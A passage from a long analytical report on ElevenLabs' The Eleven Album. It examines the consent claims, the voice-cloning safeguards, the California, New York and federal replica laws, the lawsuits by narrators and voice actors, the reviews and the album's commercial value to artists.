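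TuneCore artists can compare ElevenLabs and Suno directly because Believe now has deals with both. When it announced the Suno partnership, Believe (2026) promised to pay artists who consent and to give them a further choice about new products. Again, it's impossible to tell which deal pays better.

In *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*, which covers Universal's earlier AI deals, the law firm Manatt sensibly advises artists to understand how they'll be paid, and how the money will appear on their statements, before they opt in. A Universal artist invited onto the ElevenLabs platform could start by asking for what Udio reportedly offers, which is separate payment for training and the right to allow remixes while refusing voice imitation.

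## Checking the claims about consent

ElevenLabs called The Eleven Album the first major AI-generated album made with full permission from human artists, according to NBC News. "Permission" is vague. An artist who lets a company promote a song hasn't agreed to a voice clone, and one who accepts a clone may still want to refuse a particular advertisement. Training a model on the artist's recordings needs a separate agreement.

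### What the contributors agreed to

| Type of consent | Public evidence for the album's contributors |
|---|---|
| Appearing on the album | Good: the artists endorsed it in public |
| Having a voice cloned | Mixed: Garfunkel and Feinstein are in the catalogue, Minnelli has refused, and nothing is public about the rest |
| Each commercial use of the clone | Only ElevenLabs' stated rule, with no known licence to check it against |
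| Training a model on their work | None |

There is no reason to doubt that the artists agreed to appear. Minnelli said in a statement that the project "respects the artist's voice, the artist's choices, and the artist's ownership", and Feinstein defended it against critics of AI.

The evidence on cloning is weaker because most of it comes from ElevenLabs. On its marketplace page, ElevenLabs says every voice "is made available by its rights holder". That is probably true of Garfunkel and Feinstein, who have had months to object to their listings. But Minnelli was listed and later banned cloning, which suggests that a listing doesn't prove consent. Outsiders can't check the consent behind the album's soundalikes either, because the people concerned are unnamed.

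ElevenLabs also promises that rights holders approve each request to use a clone, but there is no public example of an approved or refused advertisement. The company has not said whether a vocal recorded for the album could help train its next model.

### The timed reading test and the watermark

Dustin Blank, ElevenLabs' partnerships lead, told NBC News that anyone using the company's professional voice-cloning feature has to read a text prompt within a set time. He said the company then checks that the reader's voice matches the recordings they uploaded. If a stranger uploaded an hour of Falvey's interviews, the stranger's voice shouldn't match.

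The test can show that the person at the microphone is the person in the recordings, but not that they understand what the clone is for or have agreed to any particular use. A singer could pass it and know nothing about an advertisement that someone later generates with the clone.

It also can't work for the dead, for whom ElevenLabs has to rely on documents and the word of whoever claims to hold the rights.

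The other safeguard is a watermark. Sophia Noel of the partnerships team said each cloned voice includes a "sonic fingerprint", a sound frequency that identifies the audio as coming from ElevenLabs. This would help after a voice had been misused. If Garfunkel heard his voice in an advertisement he had never approved, the mark could show that ElevenLabs' software produced it, and the company could presumably look for the customer responsible.

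But as Noel described it, the watermark would appear on both approved and unapproved advertisements, because it only identifies the software that made them. Garfunkel would still have to check an advertisement against the licences he had signed. Noel was also talking about cloned voices, and ElevenLabs does not guarantee a watermark on generated songs.

Neither safeguard stops someone from cloning a voice with another company's software. In January 2026, Matthew McConaughey, an investor in ElevenLabs, filed to trademark himself to protect against unauthorised AI use, according to NBC News.

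### What Consumer Reports found

In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published a study of voice-cloning products from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio and noted what each product required before cloning.

ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better checks, but IT Brew reported weaknesses in those too. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) added that the first four companies had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had consented.

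A tick box records a promise by the person making the clone. The speaker isn't involved and may never hear about it. If the promise is false, ElevenLabs can say the user broke its rules, which helps ElevenLabs somewhat but does little for the speaker.

The study was small and is now 21 months old. It can't show how often people misuse these products, but a test with one employee's voice is enough to find out whether a product has a consent check. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports concluded that the four companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and that products with so few safeguards might break existing consumer protection laws.

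Blank's email to NBC News, ten months later, comes closest to a public reply from ElevenLabs. It doesn't contradict the finding, because Blank was describing the "more advanced" professional feature, while the researchers presumably used Instant Voice Cloning, which ElevenLabs also offers. The company could have had a strict test on one product and a tick box on the other. Blank's reported answer doesn't cover whether the simpler product has changed since.

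Consumer Reports later told a Senate subcommittee that companies should do more, for example by having speakers read a script that states their consent or by collecting identifying information about customers. Such a script would improve on ElevenLabs' reading test if it also named the intended use. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint alleging that Speechify, one of the other companies, still relied on little more than a checkbox.

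The approval process on the Iconic Marketplace protects a performer from buyers who ask, but not from people who upload a recording elsewhere on ElevenLabs' site and declare that they have permission.

### Who consents for the dead

ElevenLabs tells customers that using a celebrity's voice requires permission "from the person or their estate". A person's own consent is very different from consent given by their estate, which can mean an executor, a widow, several grandchildren who disagree with each other, or a company that bought the rights.

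Under California's Civil Code, performers can pass on the right to their voice by contract, trust or will. If they don't, the right goes to the surviving family in fixed shares, and relatives who together hold more than half can decide for everyone. Suppose a singer leaves a spouse with a half share and two children with a quarter each. The spouse and one child can license the voice, even if the other child is certain the singer would have hated it. The estate's consent would be legally valid, and ElevenLabs could truthfully call the voice "officially licensed".

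An estate's consent shows who has the legal power to agree, but it's poor evidence of what the dead person wanted. Judy Garland died in 1969 and can't have had a view on AI narration. Minnelli, her daughter, represented the estate when it licensed Garland's voice for ElevenLabs' reading app, and has since forbidden the company to clone her own. The two decisions are consistent, since a daughter may know her mother's wishes well, and a reading app with content limits isn't the same as an open-ended clone. But they show that an heir can agree to something for a relative that they would refuse for themselves.

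The evidence is better when the performer left instructions. Robin Williams, for example, restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death in 2014. An estate could show a buyer a document like that, or a letter or interview on the subject. ElevenLabs doesn't publish any such evidence for the voices in its catalogue, or explain how it checks that an estate holds the rights.

In some cases, it isn't clear that the law requires anyone's consent. California's protection ends 70 years after death, and the catalogue includes Thomas Edison, who died in 1931, and Jean Harlow, who died in 1937. Other states have different limits (Indiana's is 100 years), and the law that applies can depend on where the person lived. A buyer who wants Edison's voice should ask what right the licence covers and in which states, since the answer affects what the licence is worth.

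### What a valid consent has to specify

These agreements can be compared with two California laws in force since 1 January 2025. AB 2602 covers contracts signed by living performers, and AB 1836 covers replicas of the dead.

Under AB 2602, a clause that allows a digital replica is unenforceable for new performances if all of the following are true:

- The replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
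- The clause lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a signed document, nor a union agreement that covers digital replicas.

This doesn't ban all vague clauses, though people often summarise it that way. A vague clause can still be enforceable if the performer had a lawyer. There is also an exception for uses that fit the contract and the basic character of the original recording.

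For the bookshop chain that wanted Garfunkel's voice in a Christmas advertisement, a clause allowing "one 30-second radio advertisement for a Christmas sale, in these words" would clearly be specific enough. "Any advertising" probably wouldn't be. "Voice, style, or musical identity", the phrase ElevenLabs used in January, describes what the buyer gets but not how the buyer may use it. If Garfunkel had signed a clause with either of the last two wordings without a lawyer or a union, he would have a good argument that it was unenforceable.

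AB 2602 covers agreements for "personal or professional services". That seems to include a contract to record new material for a clone, but it may not include a licence to use an existing clone with no further work from Garfunkel. He would be wise to demand the specific description anyway. The law also doesn't require a time limit, a minimum fee or approval of each script, so a contract can comply with it and still be a bad one.

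California already required consent to use a dead celebrity's voice in advertising or on merchandise. AB 1836 extended this to digital replicas in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings, with damages of at least $10,000 and exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and parody. To release a new Christmas song in Bing Crosby's cloned voice, a producer would need prior consent from whoever holds Crosby's rights. But AB 1836 has no equivalent of the "reasonably specific description", so the rights holder could give much vaguer consent than the law encourages from a living singer.

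New York has a contract law very similar to AB 2602, and both took effect on the same day. On 11 December 2025 the state added two more laws. One requires the consent of heirs or executors for commercial use of a dead person's name, image or likeness. The other requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", but it exempts audio advertisements and covers only invented performers, not replicas of recognisable people. It would therefore not require the bookshops to disclose a cloned Garfunkel voice in a New York radio advertisement.

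The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025. Under that version, a living person's licence for a digital replica would have to be signed, describe the uses reasonably specifically, and last no more than ten years. That would be much stricter than California's rule, since a vague clause would be invalid even if the artist had a lawyer. An artist about to sign should check whether Congress has passed it, but can ask for the same terms either way.

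### The audiobook narrators' lawsuit

Two groups of voice professionals have sued ElevenLabs for using voices without permission. Both cases are about speech, not The Eleven Album or the model that generated its music. Neither has produced a public finding that the company broke the law.

Audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett filed the first lawsuit on 29 August 2024 in Delaware. They alleged that ElevenLabs had trained on their narrations to make "Bella" and "Adam", two of the default voices it offered customers. Law360's *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* reports that they said the company had neither asked nor paid them. Their claims included violation of the right of publicity, bypassing copy protection and removing copyright information from the recordings.

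The two sides settled after mediation in August 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Vacker v. Eleven Labs tell judge they've reached a settlement* (2025) called it the first settlement in any of 48 copyright suits against AI companies. Some accounts date it to November, when the same site reported that the case had officially closed. In their *Joint Stipulation of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), the parties agreed to drop all claims permanently and pay their own legal costs.

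The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether the narrators received money or how ElevenLabs made the two voices. A company may settle because it could lose at trial, or just to avoid the expense of a trial when the case against it is weak.

Because the case ended early, the closest ruling comes from a suit against Lovo, another company in the Consumer Reports study. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had taken recording jobs through the freelance site Fiverr from people who turned out to be Lovo employees. They alleged that Lovo then sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their contract and right of publicity claims go ahead but dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). That suggests a performer's best protection against an unwanted clone is publicity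 law and a clear contract rather than copyright.

The actors may never collect anything. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and the judge paused the case in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the company estimated its assets at $245,224. ElevenLabs, valued at $22 billion, would be more likely to be able to pay damages.

### The Illinois voiceprint case

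Seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed the other suit, *Amer v. Eleven Labs*, in federal court in Chicago on 11 May 2026. They want to represent everyone in a similar position. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a television journalist for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks.

Their main claim is under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to give written notice of the purpose and duration and get a written release before it collects a *voiceprint*, a mathematical description of what makes one voice distinctive. The plaintiffs allege that ElevenLabs took their recordings from other platforms, extracted voiceprints and built them into its speech models without giving notice or getting releases. They also sue under Illinois publicity and consumer protection laws.

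Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) cites the Iconic Marketplace to argue that ElevenLabs clearly knows how to ask for consent, because "it does so for celebrities", and that it chose not to ask working narrators. The complaint wrongly lists McConaughey among the marketplace's voices. The comparison is still awkward for ElevenLabs, but it doesn't settle the legal question. Selling a clone of Michael Caine's voice under his name plainly requires his agreement. The plaintiffs have to show that Illinois law also requires consent when a company trains a general speech model on many voices and doesn't sell any of them by name.

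The plaintiffs first have to show that ElevenLabs used their recordings at all. According to MediaPost's *Voice Actors Sue Tech Companies Over AI Training*, they typically made this claim on "information and belief", meaning they think it is true but can't yet prove it, and acknowledged that the companies hadn't revealed their exact sources. The same law firm has brought parallel suits against eight other companies, including Apple, Google and Meta. Apple's lawyers responded that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", as quoted in The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). ElevenLabs could make the same argument, which is fair but also convenient for any company that keeps its training data secret.

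The other dispute is over what counts as a voiceprint. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that an ordinary recording isn't a voiceprint unless software analyses characteristics such as pitch and cadence in a way that can distinguish a particular speaker. In an earlier case, Meta argued that it had only "mere voice recordings" and had never used them to identify the woman suing it. The judge refused to decide the case in Meta's favour on that basis. The ruling helps the Illinois plaintiffs a little, but the woman had used Meta's own audio features, whereas they say ElevenLabs collected their voices from elsewhere.

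The law provides $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The plaintiffs claim separately under five parts of it, which would come to between $5,000 and $25,000 a person. At those rates, damages of $200 million would require between 8,000 and 40,000 successful class members. The law may also explain why ElevenLabs doesn't let Illinois residents share their voices in its Voice Library.

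The plaintiffs also want the court to make ElevenLabs identify the sources of its voice training data, and either destroy its speech models or retrain them without the disputed voiceprints. Learning the sources could matter more to performers than the money, because they could finally check whether the company had used their work.

The case was at an early stage in the latest reports. ElevenLabs and the other companies deny the allegations, according to a Reuters story quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple among tech giants in court fight over voice data* (2026). As of 20 August, the nine suits were before seven judges, and Apple had asked the court to put them before one. In late July, Google and Meta had asked the court to dismiss the cases against them. There is no report of a ruling in the ElevenLabs case, but a decision in the Google or Meta case would help indicate how it might go.

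## Judging the album as a proof of concept

A proof of concept is a small working version made to show that the full version is possible. ElevenLabs said The Eleven Album "demonstrates how artists and AI can work side by side". In the company's account, an artist could make a track with the tool, release it, earn from it, license a voice or musical identity, and presumably find repeat buyers. The album is good evidence that artists can make and release tracks this way, but very little evidence for the rest.

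### How the album worked as promotion

In its January press release, ElevenLabs started with the 13 names and the artists' endorsements, went on to the Iconic Marketplace and the deals with Kobalt and Merlin, and finished with a list of Eleven Music's features. It mentioned earlier songs by Sunsetto and Kai but didn't name any track on the album.

The press contact was Dustin Blank, the head of partnerships, whose team also takes requests from performers who want to join the marketplace. That makes sense if ElevenLabs wanted to reach other artists and their managers as well as listeners.

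Below the artists' biographies, the album page also advertises ElevenLabs' music generator and a "broad commercial license" for using the generated music "across film, podcasts, advertising, social media, and beyond". However, using the music in film requires an Enterprise plan.

Of the five artists quoted in the release, only Minnelli talked about ownership. She said she had watched her parents, Judy Garland and the film director Vincente Minnelli, create "wonderful dreams that were owned by other people". The line is effective because it explains a contract term through her family's experience. Garfunkel and Feinstein talked about humans staying in charge, while Falvey and KondZilla described using the tool. ElevenLabs itself made the other promises about ownership.

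The release's two conflicting streaming totals were also promotional, and ElevenLabs wrote only "billions" in its companion post. Neither total can include YouTube views, because KondZilla alone has many more there than either figure.

### Was it the first collaboration of its kind?

In the release, ElevenLabs said no earlier project had brought several music artists and AI together on a large scale under a "creator-first, rights-secure framework". At least two earlier projects come close.

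The first is *Hello World*, an album released in January 2018 by the French collective SKYGGE, with guests including the Belgian pop star Stromae and the Canadian singer Kiesza. Its promoters also billed it as the first "multi-artist commercial album created using Artificial Intelligence", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify’s Scientist*. Nazim (2018), in *Hello World Is the First Mainstream Music Album Composed with AI*, counted fifteen artists, two more than ElevenLabs had. The European Research Council funded the project, which also aimed to show that AI could help people make compelling music.

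The other is Dream Track, a YouTube experiment from November 2023. Nine singers, including Charli XCX, John Legend and Sia, volunteered their voices, and a small group of video creators could use them to generate songs of up to 30 seconds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *YouTube’s New A.I. Music Generation Tool Mimics the Voices of Popular Singers*. Well-known artists had agreed to work with an AI company on Dream Track, though it wasn't an album.

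ElevenLabs could still defend a narrower claim. *Hello World* used software that supplied musical material such as melodies, harmonies and rhythms, whereas Eleven Music can produce a finished recording from a written prompt. The Eleven Album may be the first multi-artist album made with that kind of generator and with the artists' public approval. The phrase "creator-first, rights-secure framework" doesn't help settle the matter, because it has no fixed meaning and the contracts are private.

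### What each side stood to gain

ElevenLabs needed artists' approval more than another song. Weatherbed saw the album as an attempt to distance the company from the ethical concerns about AI music. Major labels were already making deals with the AI music companies Suno, Udio and Klay, and Weatherbed thought ElevenLabs was appealing directly to artists to avoid missing out.

It also had bad publicity to overcome. The Australian radio station CADA had used ElevenLabs' software to create a presenter called Thy, who was on air for six months before a backlash in April 2025. The Independent's *Liza Minnelli clarifies how much AI was used in her new song* mentioned this in its coverage of the album.

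The album's timing suited ElevenLabs' investors. The company's valuation rose from $6.6 billion in autumn 2025 to $11 billion in February 2026, when Staniszewski said it was building toward a stock market listing. There is no evidence that the album affected the valuation, but a company planning to sell shares to the public would prefer news coverage of its work with Liza Minnelli to coverage of being sued by audiobook narrators.

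Minnelli had a memoir to sell, with the same title as the song and due on 10 March, seven weeks after the song came out. The Australian Women's Weekly's *Liza Minnelli releases her first new music in 13 years* called the song a companion piece to the book. If she earned $3 a copy (an invented figure), about 1,000 extra sales would earn her as much as a million streams earned the independent artist in the earlier example. The song could therefore have been a good deal for her even if hardly anyone streamed it, but a songwriter with nothing else to sell can't count on that benefit.

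Minnelli also knew ElevenLabs before the album. Far Out's *Liza Minnelli’s first music in 13 years is an AI dance track* cited a Deadline report that she came to trust the company after it re-created her mother's voice.

Garfunkel read from a memoir too. He was already on the Iconic Marketplace, so his spoken-word track could also serve as a sample for potential buyers.

Chris Lyons's firm has invested in ElevenLabs, so it could profit from the publicity even if nobody liked his track. The people behind Kai and angelbaby have an interest in listeners accepting AI music generally. Their endorsements are therefore weak evidence that an artist without these interests would benefit, even if they sincerely like the tool.

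### The reviews

The Verge and Mashable treated the album as advertising. The Verge's Weatherbed called it a "mishmash" of genres and thought having 13 artists on an album named Eleven was a missed opportunity.

Mashable's reviewer, in an article that Creative Collaboration reposted, called Minnelli's song "obnoxiously generic" and said it sounded like a failed attempt at "Barbra Streisand", a 2010 dance hit by Duck Sauce. The reviewer thought Kai's "Uno, Dos, Tres" and KondZilla's "She got that fire" were "painfully derivative", but that anyone who heard Demitri Leiros's instrumental in a film would probably have no idea AI had helped make it.

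The reviewer also admitted to finding AI music "quite soulless", so the praise for Leiros, though modest, is more persuasive than the complaints about the others. Leiros composes for film and television, and nobody has published how much of the track came from the model. If ElevenLabs trained the first model mainly on production music, as Music Business Worldwide understood, it may also be best at background instrumentals, and a singer might not get equally good results with a pop song.

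Famous names got the album into the news, but there doesn't seem to be a full review of it by a music critic. Consequence and Far Out reported the release without judging the songs. Far Out described Minnelli's song as "made entirely by AI" but also said that she speaks on it.

Some of Minnelli's fans praised her for trying something new and others objected to the AI, according to ReMIND Magazine's *Liza Minnelli Divides Fans With AI in Her First Song*. She first replied that she was "happy as a clam" and told people to go and dance. A week later she wrote that mean comments about her posts, book and music did hurt, as quoted in BroadwayWorld's *Liza Minnelli Responds to Backlash Over AI Use in New Song* (2026). ElevenLabs' promises about ownership and revenue don't protect artists from such backlash. An artist with a loyal audience should consider that risk before agreeing to a similar project,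 and may want to announce on the first day which parts are human.

### The supporters' case

Feinstein said George Gershwin was always interested in technology, and that people who see AI as a threat overlook what it can do with "art direction and guidance". In his view, the software may offer endless options, but creators have to make the final choices. This reasonably describes how many producers work, but it doesn't show whether the options are any good. Choosing between generated versions also may not be enough for copyright.

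KondZilla, a Brazilian brand, did comment on quality and said it was "genuinely impressed". It experimented with elements of Brazilian funk and ended up with an English-language trap and R&B track, the one Mashable's reviewer found derivative. KondZilla looked forward to making a full Brazilian funk track "as the technology evolves", which suggests the model couldn't yet make one well enough. That is a serious limitation for a brand known for the genre.

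Falvey's case is the most practical. Songwriters often write a melody and words over a track that a producer has made, and Falvey did the same with a generated one, calling it "a familiar process in an entirely new way". Songwriters who have no producer, or can't afford one, could find that useful whether or not they accept the press release's other claims, though producers who would otherwise have made the tracks might not welcome it.

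### Testing the offer step by step

The album shows that people can make a track with ElevenLabs' tools, at least if they are experienced and have the company's attention. Nobody has published how many versions the contributors generated, how much they edited the results elsewhere, or whether ElevenLabs' staff helped. Those details would matter to a songwriter whose plan limits the number of attempts.

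**Releasing it** also works. BroadwayWorld reported that Minnelli's song was on all streaming platforms by 29 January, so any exclusive deal with Spotify had either ended within eight days or never covered her song. Other artists may not be able to sell their tracks everywhere, though. eWeek reported that Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, had banned all AI-generated music shortly before the album came out.

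Earnings for the album's tracks aren't public. ElevenLabs hasn't released stream counts, and none appear in the news coverage. Spotify displays play counts for most songs, so a manager can look up each track before taking the album as a model. Spotify's counts would leave out other services and wouldn't show what the artist received.

Generated music can find listeners. The Velvet Sundown, supposedly an indie band, got more than a million plays on Spotify before admitting that all its songs were AI-generated, according to NBC News. But many of those listeners presumably thought they were hearing a human band, whereas ElevenLabs' contributors were open about using AI. The Velvet Sundown's play count therefore doesn't show how many people would choose a song they knew was partly generated.

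Two of the album's 13 contributors, Garfunkel and Feinstein, are in the Iconic Marketplace's current catalogue. Garfunkel joined before the album, so only Feinstein could have joined because of it. Minnelli is absent, though The Independent listed her as part of the marketplace in the same article that quoted her ban on cloning. The late November catalogue in ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech avec des voix célèbres, sous licence officielle* includes her mother, Judy Garland. All of these licences are for speech, and there is no known licence for any contributor's musical identity.

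**Finding repeat buyers.** No company has publicly named a campaign that used a contributor's cloned voice, so there are no known buyers, first-time or repeat. Music Business Worldwide's September 2026 summary of ElevenLabs' celebrity voice deals mentioned only one finished product, Matthew McConaughey's own newsletter, and McConaughey isn't on the album.

Some deals may be private, since a company could use Garfunkel's voice in a staff training video and never announce it. But advertisers usually pay for a famous voice because they want people to recognise it, so a successful campaign would be hard to keep quiet. The marketplace has been open for more than a year, and ElevenLabs has good reason to publicise a successful example.

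The $11 million in Voice Library payments can't include any income from the album, because ElevenLabs was already giving that figure two months before the album came out (Speech Technology, *ElevenLabs Partners with Iconic Hollywood Actors*). The company still used the figure to introduce ElevenMusic in April 2026, saying that it was extending "a similar model to music".

### What happened to the series

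ElevenLabs thought the idea was worth repeating, but none of the January contributors appeared on Vol. 2. The closest thing to a returning artist is Patrikios, who joined the Music Marketplace in March.

The second volume had fewer celebrities. Music Business Worldwide said it concentrated on songwriters and producers who had worked behind the scenes on major records. The seven acts that ElevenLabs added to the album page are:

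- Kes, an R&B singer and songwriter whose credits include Rihanna and Janet Jackson
- Justin Love, a Grammy-winning songwriter who has worked with H.E.R.
- Danger Twins, a project of the Nashville songwriter Amy Stroup
- Lei Swan, a dance-pop artist and ballroom performer
- Stefano, who makes soul, R&B and jazz
- Poison Ivory, who mixes post-punk and grunge
- Skye Louise, a jazz and R&B vocalist.

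Stroup has placed music in more than 30 film and television productions, including *Grey's Anatomy*. Her contract may allow her to place her Vol. 2 track there too, but a songwriter who followed her example on a standard Eleven Music plan couldn't put the result on television.

Executive producer Roahn Hylton said of the new volume, "Real artists made these songs, and real singers performed the vocals." That sounds like a response to complaints about the first volume, parts of which were reportedly generated entirely by AI. The involvement of artists and singers also makes Vol. 2 better evidence that musicians can use the tool as part of their usual work.

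In January, ElevenLabs wanted to show that professionals could make songs with its generator, but it designed Vol. 2 for listeners to remix in the ElevenMusic app, which also features the first volume. Billboard described the relaunched app as a significant shift from customers who needed production music to everyday fans. The second album therefore tests whether people want to remix an artist's songs, but ElevenLabs hasn't published the number of remixes or what the seven acts earned from them.

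The public praise again came from people involved. Stroup said the app offered ways to connect with fans she had never seen before, and her manager, Kevin Jonas Sr., praised it for letting artists keep ownership. Their opinions are useful, especially on what the app is like to use, but neither gave any figures.

### Did the album lead to the Universal deal?

There is no public evidence that the album helped bring about ElevenLabs' deal with Universal. When the companies announced the agreement in September 2026, they didn't mention The Eleven Album or name any of its contributors. They listed ElevenLabs' existing music products as ElevenMusic and the Music API, which supplies the models to other businesses. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, praised ElevenLabs' "leadership in AI audio" and said the two companies agreed about responsible AI. Music Business Worldwide's report on the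 deal covered ElevenLabs' background at length but didn't mention the album either.

The album may have helped ElevenLabs look like a company that artists could work with, and Universal's executives may have noticed. But Universal was already willing to license music to AI companies, having signed agreements with Udio, Stability AI and Klay before the album came out.
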